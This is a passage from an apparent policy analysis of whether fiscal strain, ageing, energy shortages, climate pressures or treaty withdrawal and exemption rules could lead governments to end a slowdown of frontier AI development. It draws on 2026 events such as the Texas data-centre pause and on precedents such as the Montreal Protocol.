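Longer lives need not strain public finances if medicine also keeps people healthy enough to work for longer. Treatments of the kind Bostrom hopes for would remove most of the cost of old age. But governments would have to raise the retirement age, because a pension system in which people stopped working at 67 and lived for centuries would collapse.

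### Is AI the only way to avoid a debt crisis?

Elon Musk makes the strongest claim of this kind. He said in February that AI and robots are "the only thing that could solve the national debt" and that America is certain to go bankrupt without them (Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*). He is right that the present path cannot continue indefinitely. Interest on the debt already costs about $1 trillion a year, more than the military budget.

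But Congress could stabilise the debt without AI. If interest and growth rates were equal in 2036, it would need to eliminate a primary deficit of 2.1 percent of GDP. Doing this through taxes alone would require about 12 percent more revenue than CBO expects. The gap would be larger if interest rates exceeded growth, and it would widen as more people retired. Closing the gap would be very unpopular, but it is well within what rich countries have done before. Congress also rescued Social Security in 1983, when the retirement fund was months from running out, by raising the future retirement age and beginning to tax some benefits.

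Musk also expects AI to make prices fall, which is a problem for his argument. Suppose output grew by 6 percent a year while prices fell by 4 percent. GDP in dollars would grow by less than 2 percent a year. In the earlier example, with interest still at 4 percent, debt would then reach about 157 percent of GDP in ten years. Interest rates would probably fall too, but the government would still owe the same number of dollars on its old bonds.

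The prediction of bankruptcy is also doubtful if it means default, because the United States borrows in its own currency and its central bank can buy government bonds. The more likely dangers are inflation, high interest rates and sudden spending cuts. *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* (Riedl, 2026) argues that Congress cannot simply wait for AI to fix the deficit, a warning that applies with or without a slowdown.

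Musk's claim also covers AI in general, while a slowdown would affect only the gain from newer models. As a rough guide, suppose that the entire 39-point reduction in debt depended on newer models and grew with the square of time, since each year's saving would be larger than the last. American debt in 2056 would then be higher by about 5 percent of GDP after a two-year delay, and by about 35 percent after a twenty-year halt. The true losses would be smaller, because permitted AI would provide some of the growth in either case.

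A government that wanted to restart AI development to relieve its budget would have to avoid counting the same benefit twice. Growth makes people better off, but lower public debt mostly results from that growth, and much of it only changes who pays whom, since many taxpayers also own government bonds or expect a pension. The benefit to weigh against the risk from AI is therefore the growth, plus any harm the restart would prevent by averting a debt crisis or badly planned cuts.

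### Ageing countries and automation

A shortage of workers can lead firms to automate. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that, between the early 1990s and 2014, countries whose workforces aged faster installed more industrial robots. Ageing accounted for about a third of the differences in robot adoption between countries. They argued that factories rely on middle-aged people for manual work, so when there are fewer of them, wages rise and robots become worth buying. In an earlier paper, they found no sign that GDP per person grew more slowly in countries that aged faster.

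This finding is good news for ageing countries, but it hardly supports restarting frontier AI development. The robots in the study were specialised machines, most of which would be legal under any proposed limit on frontier AI. The finding also may not apply to language models, because they mostly do office work, while ageing societies are especially short of workers for physical jobs such as nursing and construction.

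Japan's government presents AI as one answer to a shrinking population and a lack of workers, and a plan it adopted in December 2025 aims to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Its health ministry expects the country to need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, 570,000 more than it had in 2022. A language model can write a carer's reports, which take up a significant part of the working day, but it cannot lift someone out of bed. Frontier research might help develop robots that could do so safely, but they would also need better hands and batteries, years of testing, and patients willing to use them.

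A government in this position has reason to oppose limits on using AI, but less reason to oppose limits on training larger models. If a slowdown treaty interfered with care robots, Japan could reasonably ask to exempt them.

### A sudden crisis in the bond market

Debt can strain a budget for decades without causing a crisis. Japan's government owes more than 200 percent of GDP, yet it has borrowed cheaply for most of the past thirty years, largely from its own citizens and central bank. A crisis starts when investors doubt that they will be repaid or that their money will keep its value. They then demand higher interest, which makes the debt harder to pay and gives them more reason to worry.

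Suppose a government's debt is 120 percent of GDP, a third of it comes due within a year, and investors demand interest rates 3 percentage points higher than before. Its annual interest bill rises by 1.2 percent of GDP once it has replaced the maturing bonds, and by a total of 3.6 percent once it has replaced the rest. The CRFB warned in January that some form of fiscal crisis was almost inevitable unless the United States changed course, though it said nobody could know when. Brookings notes that the gap between American interest rates and growth will keep widening after 2036, so debt could grow explosively.

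In a bond crisis, governments usually have to act within days or weeks. In November 2011, the interest rate on Italy's ten-year bonds rose above 7 percent and the prime minister resigned. By the end of December, his successor had passed a law raising retirement ages. In September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Long-term interest rates jumped, and the Bank of England started buying bonds five days after the announcement. Within a month, a new finance minister had abandoned most of the cuts.

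Restarting frontier AI development would be a strange response to a bond-market crisis, because the extra tax revenue would take years to arrive. Investors who believed in the future growth might still buy bonds at once. But a restart could also raise interest rates. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have argued that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich soon, or to kill them. AI companies would also be borrowing heavily to build data centres. A finance minister who announced a restart to calm the bond market could therefore make matters worse.

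The danger is greater for a government that has already spent the gains it expects from AI. The Trump administration forecasts growth of 3 percent a year, while others assume 2 percent, and AI appears to be a significant part of the reason, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). After ten years at 2 percent, the economy would be about 9 percent smaller than after ten years at 3 percent, and tax revenue would probably fall short by a similar amount. If such a government accepted an AI slowdown, critics could blame the slowdown for the budget shortfall, even if the forecast had never been realistic.

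### Would the strain end a slowdown?

Strained public finances are a weak reason to end a slowdown of a year or two, because the delay would cost little and governments have other remedies that work sooner. They are a stronger reason to end a twenty-year halt, since economies would have missed much of the possible growth and politicians might already have used the less painful tax rises and spending cuts. Even then, AI would relieve public finances much more reliably if governments first learned to tax the income it produced.

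Nearly all rich countries, and China, need economic growth to help pay for their ageing populations. It is easier to imagine them agreeing to relax a treaty for this reason than during a war, because growth that pays for American pensions does not threaten Chinese pensioners. But Japan, Italy and South Korea, which are ageing fastest or have the heaviest costs, have little control over frontier AI. The United States and China may also face the pressure at different times.

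Ageing lasts longer than any other economic need, and would outlast the decision to restart, the training of new models and several changes of government. Like weak growth, it rarely forces a decision on a particular day, so it would mostly make legislators reluctant to renew a limit. An exception is the exhaustion of Social Security's retirement fund in 2032. A two-year slowdown would be over by then, but during a longer one, Congress would have to choose between higher taxes, lower pensions and more borrowing, while AI companies offered growth as an alternative. Borrowing to cover the 22 percent shortfall in benefits would cost only about 1 percent of GDP a year, so Congress would probably do that before ending a slowdown.

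## Energy shortages and climate emergencies

An energy shortage can make a government want less AI because AI uses a great deal of electricity, whereas pandemics, wars and pension costs can all make it want more. Climate change is a slower problem that AI might help to solve, although running AI also causes emissions.

### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2025 they used 485 TWh, an average of about 55 gigawatts. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of the total. A year earlier, the agency's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 TWh for 2030. Investment boomed between the two reports, but shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment limit how quickly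 companies can build.

These totals include data centres that run websites and store photographs, but consumption in AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025. The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but people are increasingly using AI to generate videos and run agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

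Three percent of the world's electricity is a small share, but data centres draw much of it in a few places. Epoch puts the power demand of six finished buildings on a campus in Abilene, Texas, at 618 megawatts (cited in Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). That is roughly the average demand of half a million American homes. A training run that used all of it for 100 days would consume about 1.5 TWh, or 0.3 percent of what the world's data centres used in 2025. Stopping the run could help Texas meet demand on a very cold night, though it would hardly affect the world's electricity supply.

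### The Texas pause on data centres

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to audit every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid, and to let none go ahead until the audit was finished (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests for 474 GW of power, more than five times the state's record demand. About 90 percent came from data centres (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026).

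Most of those projects will never be built. Data centres account for about 427 GW of the requests, nearly four times the average power the IEA expects all the world's data centres to draw in 2030. But ERCOT could not tell which requests were serious, and it has to plan power lines years ahead.

Texas's pause on connections covered all kinds of data centre, including those that mine cryptocurrency. It probably did not cover sites outside the main grid or those that generate all their own power (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification*, 2026). About 300 large data centres faced delays (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). New York had begun a year-long halt on similar projects in July (IBTimes UK, *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*).

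In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, with no fixed end date (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026). Campaigners soon noticed that the environmental agency was still approving some construction permits. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, when ERCOT had finished collecting information for the audit but had not yet published any findings. One of the first permits apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

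Abbott had told the agency to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", which was not due until 10 December, but officials in effect accepted the unfinished review. Abbott had meanwhile lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep data-centre approvals paused until legislators passed stricter rules. The permit pause therefore ended early, but another may begin when she takes office in January.

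Abbott ordered the Texas pause because of concerns about the grid, water supplies and household bills, not AI safety. It probably slowed frontier AI very little, because companies could keep using finished data centres, build in another state or install gas generators on site. Still, Abbott, a conservative, stopped new connections within a year of calling Texas the country's AI epicentre, while the federal government was refusing to slow AI at all.

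### Blackouts and the fuel crisis of 2026

In a short power emergency, a data centre can keep training AI models on its backup generators, which leaves more grid power for homes. But these generators usually have fuel for only a few days. From 24 to 27 January 2026, the federal government let ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, order data centres to run on backup generators as a last resort, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). In May, the government gave the same authority to PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, for use before or during rolling blackouts, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026). The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists another order for PJM in October. A 2025 Texas law goes further and makes large new users accept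 disconnection in an emergency, according to Kern.

The war with Iran caused a much longer shortage. From 28 February it choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. According to the IEA, this caused the largest disruption in the history of the oil market and cut the world's supply of liquefied natural gas by about 20 percent. Within about a month, 60 governments had announced 185 measures in response (Gabbatiss, *How 60 nations have responded to the global energy crisis*, 2026). At least 28 countries cut fuel taxes and 17 capped fuel prices. Others limited driving or burned more coal. The Philippines declared a year-long national emergency, and inspectors checked the air conditioning in more than 1,000 government offices in a week (BusinessWorld, *Marcos orders power, fuel cuts as war threatens supply*, 2026).

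Gabbatiss mentions no measure that restricted AI or sped it up. His count stops in early April, and Winston (2026) reported that more than 115 countries had acted by August, so a later measure may have done either. But governments facing an actual fuel shortage mostly turned to taxes, coal and shorter working weeks. The Texas pause came during the same crisis, but Abbott attributed it to the large number of connection requests, not the war.

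The crisis could also have slowed AI by interrupting chip supplies. Taiwan gets more than a third of its liquefied gas from the Middle East and keeps about 11 days in reserve, according to The Straits Times' *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling, though South Korean firms reportedly had around six months' supply. The article warned in March that chip production could eventually stop. Amazon and Alphabet still raised their AI investment plans in July, so the shortage had evidently not ended the boom, though a complete blockade of Taiwan would be far more disruptive.

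### How scarcity could tighten a slowdown

A government that has to ration electricity can stop AI training more easily than most other uses of power. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training, so they can stop a run and resume it weeks later. Switching off models that hospitals and businesses already use would do more immediate harm. In a long shortage, frontier training might therefore be among the first things to stop, even in a country with no limit on AI. Where a limit existed, few people would want to loosen it, because that would add to demand for power.

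A limit on training does not automatically save electricity. If a company is barred from training a larger model, it can use the same chips to run existing models for more customers, and the data centre will draw about as much power as before. To relieve the grid, a government would have to limit data centres' total consumption, which would also affect specialised models and safety research.

An energy shortage is also a poor substitute for a safety rule because it ends once more power is available. The IEA expects on-site gas generators to supply perhaps 15 to 27 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030, mostly in the United States. Reliable on-site supply requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than demand, so a campus that needs 100 megawatts must install 130 to 170. The extra capacity is expensive, but a company competing to build frontier AI may be willing to pay for it.

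High electricity bills could prolong the pressure on AI development. Amos Hochstein, a former US energy envoy, warned in November that rising bills near new data centres could undermine public support for AI investment, according to Khaleej Times' *Hormuz disruption drives up energy costs as AI fuels demand for electricity* (2026). People worried about their bills and people worried about superintelligence could support the same restriction, but the first group would have little reason to keep it once electricity was cheap again.

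### How much AI could reduce emissions

The IEA's 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings would lower carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 by about 1.4 billion tonnes, or roughly 5 percent of emissions from energy. The agency did not present this as a forecast and saw no sign that such adoption was under way.

The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues reached a larger figure in *Green and intelligent*, also published in 2025. For electricity, meat and dairy, and passenger cars, they estimated how much sooner AI could make low-carbon alternatives attractive enough for most people to adopt. They found that this could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, counting all greenhouse gases. Much of that estimate depends on guesses about consumers, such as how many would give up beef for a better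 substitute.

| Estimate for 2035 | Emissions AI could avoid | Emissions from data centres |
|---|---|---|
| IEA (2025 report) | 1.4 billion tonnes | 0.3 to 0.5 billion tonnes |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes | 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes |

The IEA now expects data centres to emit about 0.35 billion tonnes in 2035. Even under the least favourable combination in each row, AI avoids at least twice as much as it emits. But the emissions are almost certain, because they come from running the computers, while the savings depend on millions of firms and households changing what they do. So far AI's energy use is growing faster than its use against climate change, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

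Economic growth could also cancel some of the gain. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 percent of final energy consumption. Extra growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in the same year. Whether emissions rose or fell would then depend mainly on where the energy came from.

The IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions cuts come entirely from existing applications, so a limit on new models would not prevent them. As an upper bound, suppose a slowdown prevented all the cuts in Stern's highest estimate, 5.4 billion tonnes a year. Climate scientists estimate that a thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C. In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), R. Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100.

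| Length of slowdown | Emissions not avoided | Extra warming | Extra deaths by 2100 | Break-even risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10.8 billion tonnes | 0.005°C | 2.4 million | 0.03% |
| 20 years | 108 billion tonnes | 0.05°C | 24 million | 0.3% |

If only a tenth of the savings needed newer models, every figure after the first column would be ten times smaller. Bressler also assumed that emissions would stay very high all century, which now looks unlikely, so his estimated death rate is probably too high. Even so, 24 million deaths would be more than the excess deaths in the first two years of the Covid pandemic. Few people, however, would connect any single death with a limit on AI.

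### Which models the climate uses need

| Use | What does most of the work | Would it need AI beyond the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Running grids and predicting faults | Specialised models and ordinary software | No |
| Forecasting weather, wind and sunshine | Specialised models | No |
| Finding materials for batteries and solar cells | Specialised models and laboratories | Mostly no |
| Controlling fusion experiments | Specialised models | No |
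| Drafting permit applications | Existing general models | No |
| Designing a working fusion plant, or running robots that build power stations | Teams of engineers, possibly with future general models | Possibly |

Some of this work, such as weather forecasting, takes little computing power. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a 2023 model that predicts the weather ten days ahead, for about four weeks on 32 chips. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty might require approval for such a run but would not prohibit it.

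It is less clear how much frontier AI would help with materials. In 2023, DeepMind's GNoME model predicted that about 380,000 new crystals would be stable, far more than laboratories could make and test. Critics replied that few were clearly both new and useful. A general model that could account for manufacturing as well as chemistry might pick better candidates, but someone would still have to produce them cheaply and test whether batteries made from them lasted ten years.

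Fusion, the process that powers the sun, depends even more on hardware. In 2022 DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory used a specialised model to control the magnets that hold the superheated fuel in place. Commercial plants would also need materials that survive years of radiation. Newer AI might suggest such materials, but engineers would need long tests to be sure of them.

### Why building sets the pace

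Cheap clean technology already exists. Solar panels cost about 90 percent less than in 2010, and many countries could install far more of them if they had the power lines. The IEA reported in 2023 that new grid lines commonly take 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, while wind and solar farms take 1 to 5. In the United States, projects that began operating in 2023 typically did so nearly five years after requesting a grid connection, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

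Suppose a wind farm takes one year to design, four years to get permits and a grid connection, and two years to build. If AI made the design instant, the project would take six years instead of seven. Halving the wait for permits and the connection would cut it to five, even with no help on the design. Existing models could help with the paperwork, but a well-written application will not stop a landowner from opposing a power line.

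Energy companies also have trouble using the AI they already have. In an IEA survey, they named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Data is often fragmented, and policies that make electricity data public cover only 10 percent of the world's consumption. Training staff and publishing data would help more now than a newer model would.

The best reply is that AI could lower costs and speed up construction. If it found a way to drill cheaply into hot rock almost anywhere, geothermal plants could be built near the cities they supply, with fewer long power lines. AI-controlled robots might build plants day and night. Cheaper technology is also easier to support politically, because people do not have to make sacrifices to adopt it. Solar panels spread quickly largely because they became cheap.

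The history of solar power supports part of this reply. Much of the fall in price came from manufacturers learning as they made more panels, and the price has dropped by roughly 20 percent or more each time total production doubled. An AI discovery that cut the price by 20 percent would be worth about one doubling, which has recently taken around three years. Such a discovery would be valuable but not transformative, unless AI made many of them or could also build the plants. The loss from forgoing these discoveries would be small in a two-year slowdown but could be very large in a twenty-year one.

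### Cooling the planet on purpose

Suppose that heatwaves kill several million people in one summer and harvests fail on three continents. Cutting emissions or inventing a better battery would not cool the planet in time for the next harvest. Governments might consider stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft spread sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up. The gas forms tiny particles that reflect some sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so.

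Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could cost little more than $2 billion a year over the first 15 years, although it would need a new kind of aircraft. One large country could afford this alone. The side effects are harder to estimate, but they could include changes in rainfall and damage to the ozone layer. If carbon dioxide kept accumulating and the flights stopped suddenly, the warming that the particles had prevented for decades could occur within a few years.

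AI could help governments compare plans for cooling the planet. Specialised models can approximate a slow climate simulation and test thousands of flight patterns, but a model trained only on past weather may fail once people have deliberately altered the atmosphere. Researchers would still need physical simulations and measurements from the stratosphere. A small trial would not show how a plan would affect rainfall, because the effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather. A frontier model might make a more convincing prediction than existing tools, but researchers could fully check it only by carrying out the cooling.

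Future AI could contribute more by designing safer particles to reflect sunlight, or a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. But removing enough carbon dioxide to matter would require a huge construction project, which would not be finished in time to cool the next summer. AI also cannot decide how cool the planet should be. India might want more cooling than Russia, and a country that suffered a drought after flights began spreading the particles would probably blame the flights, regardless of any model's results.

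Once the aircraft existed, deliberate cooling would lower temperatures faster than restarting frontier AI development could, so it might weaken the climate argument for ending a slowdown, at least for a while. It would also make any later catastrophe, including one caused by AI, more dangerous, because survivors might be unable to keep the aircraft flying.

### The pressure from shortage and warming

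An energy shortage is hardly ever a credible reason to restart frontier AI. A newer model cannot supply the missing fuel, and training it uses power that is already scarce. A fuel shortage can affect many countries at once, but not equally. The 2026 shortage hit Asia hardest and the Americas much less, so the United States, which had the most control over frontier AI, had less need for relief. That shortage lasted long enough to train a model, but a lasting shortage strengthens the case for rationing AI more than for expanding it. The most likely exception is an exemption for AI that runs the grid, though specialised systems could do most of that work.

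Climate change will outlast any slowdown, and it harms every country to some extent. But it is a weak reason to restart frontier AI development, because the AI most useful for addressing it is already legal and the slowest part of cutting emissions is construction. After a twenty-year halt, the argument for newer AI would be more credible, especially if clean technology had stopped getting cheaper. Political leaders would also have to care about climate change. The United States formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and a government that rejects limits on emissions is unlikely to end an AI slowdown for the climate's sake, though a later government might.

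## Emergency exemptions and withdrawal from agreements

A government that wants newer AI than an agreement allows can withdraw on its own or ask for an exemption, which usually requires the other parties' consent. Exemptions therefore suit a need that many countries share at once, such as a vaccine, while a government that fears a rival is more likely to withdraw. The usual wording of withdrawal clauses also makes withdrawal more likely in that case.

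### The standard withdrawal clause

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared how eight agreements on weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer can end. None sets conditions under which the whole agreement lapses because it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover states that want to leave early.

Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Proposed AI treaties have reused this clause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which a state could leave by giving six months' notice and a written statement of the events. Scher and colleagues use nearly the same wording, but would require a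 departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment during the notice period.

| Agreement | Notice | Reason required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | None | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | North Korea (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States |
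| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year | None | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 1 year | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Miotti's draft AI treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events | |
| Draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues | 1 year | Extraordinary events | |

A rival's secret AI programme would easily fit this wording, because it threatens national security and AI is the subject of the treaty. A pandemic also threatens a country's supreme interests, but its connection to the treaty is less direct. The government would have to argue that the treaty withholds AI that could save lives. The preamble to the draft by Scher and colleagues would support this argument a little, because in it the parties declare that they want to preserve access to the benefits of AI. A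 debt crisis caused by an ageing population would hardly count as extraordinary, because official forecasters have predicted it for decades. Among pandemics, one that somebody caused with AI would fit best, but it would make most governments want tighter limits on AI.

The withdrawing state decides for itself whether the events qualify, so the wording cannot stop a determined government from leaving. But it does influence the reason the government gives. A president who wants to leave because of a recession would find it easier to cite China in the notice. That could do more damage than citing the recession, because a foreign government that thinks the notice describes it as a dangerous rival may restart its own programme.

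### Two disputed withdrawals

In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Russian defences against long-range missiles. He said the treaty hindered work on protecting Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Bush already wanted to leave before the attacks of 11 September, and missile defences would have been useless against the hijacked airliners. The attacks still made withdrawal easier to defend. President Putin called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it.

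The main legal challenge came from thirty-two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, who sued on the grounds that the president needed the consent of Congress to withdraw. A judge dismissed the case in December 2002 without settling that question. An American president could therefore probably take the country out of an AI treaty alone, even though joining it would normally require the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

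North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day of the three-month notice period remained. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty. The United States and many other countries have never recognised the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and United Nations sanctions have not persuaded it to give up its weapons. A state leaving an AI agreement could finish training its model before the legal dispute over its withdrawal was settled.

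### Five years, with four months' notice

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing it and propose them to the parties. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, any party could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind, but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a facility for them. The fastest planned gigawatt data centre would take 12 months to build, while the fastest frontier facility completed so far took about four. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to exceed the limit by the time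 the facility was ready. If its intelligence agencies took two months to notice the site, the member would still be bound by the limit for two months after that. Reliable chip tracking would give more warning and allow a longer notice period. Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010.

With a notice period, a short emergency would also end before a withdrawal took effect. Many bond-market crises would be over within four months, and a 12-month period would have been longer than the wait for Moderna's Covid vaccine. Drafters will prefer a short period if they worry mainly about rivals and a long one if they worry about panic.

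The five-year term also creates pressure. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected a fixed time limit to lapse could spend the last part of it preparing to expand, and that lobbyists would know when to act. An emergency in the fifth year would therefore be more dangerous to the agreement than the same emergency in the second. In the fifth year, a government could also leave by refusing to extend the agreement, without having to withdraw.

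### A treaty without an exit

If no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the general rules for treaties, would then apply. All the parties could agree to end the agreement at any time, but one party could leave alone only if the parties had meant to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implied such a right.

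Article 62 of the convention makes a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely example in AI is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A pandemic would probably not qualify, because everyone knows that pandemics happen and because a ban on large training runs requires the same thing during a pandemic as before it, even if it is more painful to obey.

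The International Court of Justice applied the rule strictly in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a joint project with Czechoslovakia to dam the Danube, citing the end of communism, the project's reduced economic value and new environmental knowledge. The court held that these changes, even taken together, did not transform the two countries' obligations radically enough. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty to revive its economy would have a similar argument and probably lose.

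A plea of necessity fits a pandemic better. It excuses a state for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. This is hard to prove when permitted AI and faster trials might also help, and Hungary lost on necessity too. Necessity also leaves the treaty in force, so the limit would apply again once the danger had passed. However, a court judgment would not restrain a great power for long. Finke warns that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom, so an agreement without an exit probably needs good exemptions.

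### Asthma inhalers and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts ozone-destroying chemicals, required rich countries to stop making and importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the start of 1996. Manufacturers had used these gases in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Many people with asthma still depended on inhalers that used CFCs to spray the medicine, and companies had only just begun to sell alternatives.

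The parties had agreed on a test for exemptions in 1992. A use was essential only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if there was no feasible and acceptable alternative. Governments also had to show that they had taken all economically feasible steps to limit the use and that existing stocks would not suffice. Each government applied for a quantity, a panel of technical experts reviewed the application, and the parties decided together whether to grant the exemption, usually for only a year or two at a time.

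The inhaler exemptions began in 1996, and the last one, for China, covered 2015. In the late 1990s, inhaler makers used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, around 1 percent of peak annual world consumption. The quantities shrank as companies introduced inhalers with other propellants. Many patients in the United States had to pay more for the replacements, which were still under patent there. The general ban stayed in force during the nearly twenty years of exemptions and after they ended.

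The treaty set a looser test for methyl bromide, a pesticide that also harms the ozone layer, by allowing "critical" uses where losing it would cause significant market disruption. In 2005, the first year of the ban in rich countries, the United States obtained permission for about 37 percent of the amount it had used in 1991. Those exemptions dwindled too, but growers had little reason to switch quickly. An AI treaty that allowed exemptions to prevent economic disruption could have the same problem on a much larger scale, because nearly any industry could claim to need a better model.

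### Risky virus research

In the summer of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers at another government site found forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October, the White House paused federal funding for new experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading among mammals through the air. Officials asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

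The head of a funding agency could exempt a project from the pause if it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let 10 of them go ahead, according to Francis Collins, its director at the time. Five of the 10 were about influenza and five about MERS, which was then killing people in Saudi Arabia. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice in order to test drugs and vaccines. This would make the virus more harmful to a mammal, which was why the work had been paused and also why it was exempted.

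The NIH both funded the research and judged its urgency, and it exempted nearly half the projects. Its officials could also decide that the pause did not cover an experiment, which had much the same effect as an exemption but was not counted as one. In 2016 they decided this about planned work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which the NIH funded through the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance. They told the researchers to stop if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

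The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months, when the government began to review risky projects one by one before funding them. The exemptions did not end it, because officials had always intended it to last only until they had written a permanent policy. For an AI slowdown, the greater worry is that a company or ministry that wanted a new model might also get to decide whether the limit applied to it.

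### European gene-modification rules in 2020

Several Covid vaccines, including those from Oxford and Johnson & Johnson, used a harmless, genetically modified virus. European Union law treats such a vaccine as a genetically modified organism. Before a trial, developers needed an environmental assessment or consent in each country, and national authorities applied the rules differently. The slowest country could therefore delay a trial planned across several.

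The European Commission proposed suspending these requirements on 17 June 2020. The European Parliament agreed on 10 July, by 505 votes to 67 with 109 abstentions, and the suspension took effect on 18 July. It covered every trial of a product meant to treat or prevent Covid, so developers did not have to apply case by case or prove that they had no alternative. They still had to limit foreseeable harm to the environment and get an environmental assessment before selling the product.

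The suspension was to last as long as the World Health Organization (WHO) considered Covid a pandemic or the Commission recognised an emergency in Europe. The WHO ended its international emergency in May 2023, but it had no formal procedure at the time for declaring a pandemic over, so a seemingly precise expiry date was open to argument. Trials that had already begun could continue even after the suspension ended.

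The general rules survived for other medicines, but in 2023 the Commission proposed a permanent, simpler procedure for trials of genetically modified medicines. Three years without the old procedure had probably made it harder to defend. A government that suspended an AI limit for a year without visible harm would face the same argument against restoring it, but a safe year would be weaker evidence in that case because the danger people fear from AI is rare and enormous.

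### What the draft AI treaties would allow

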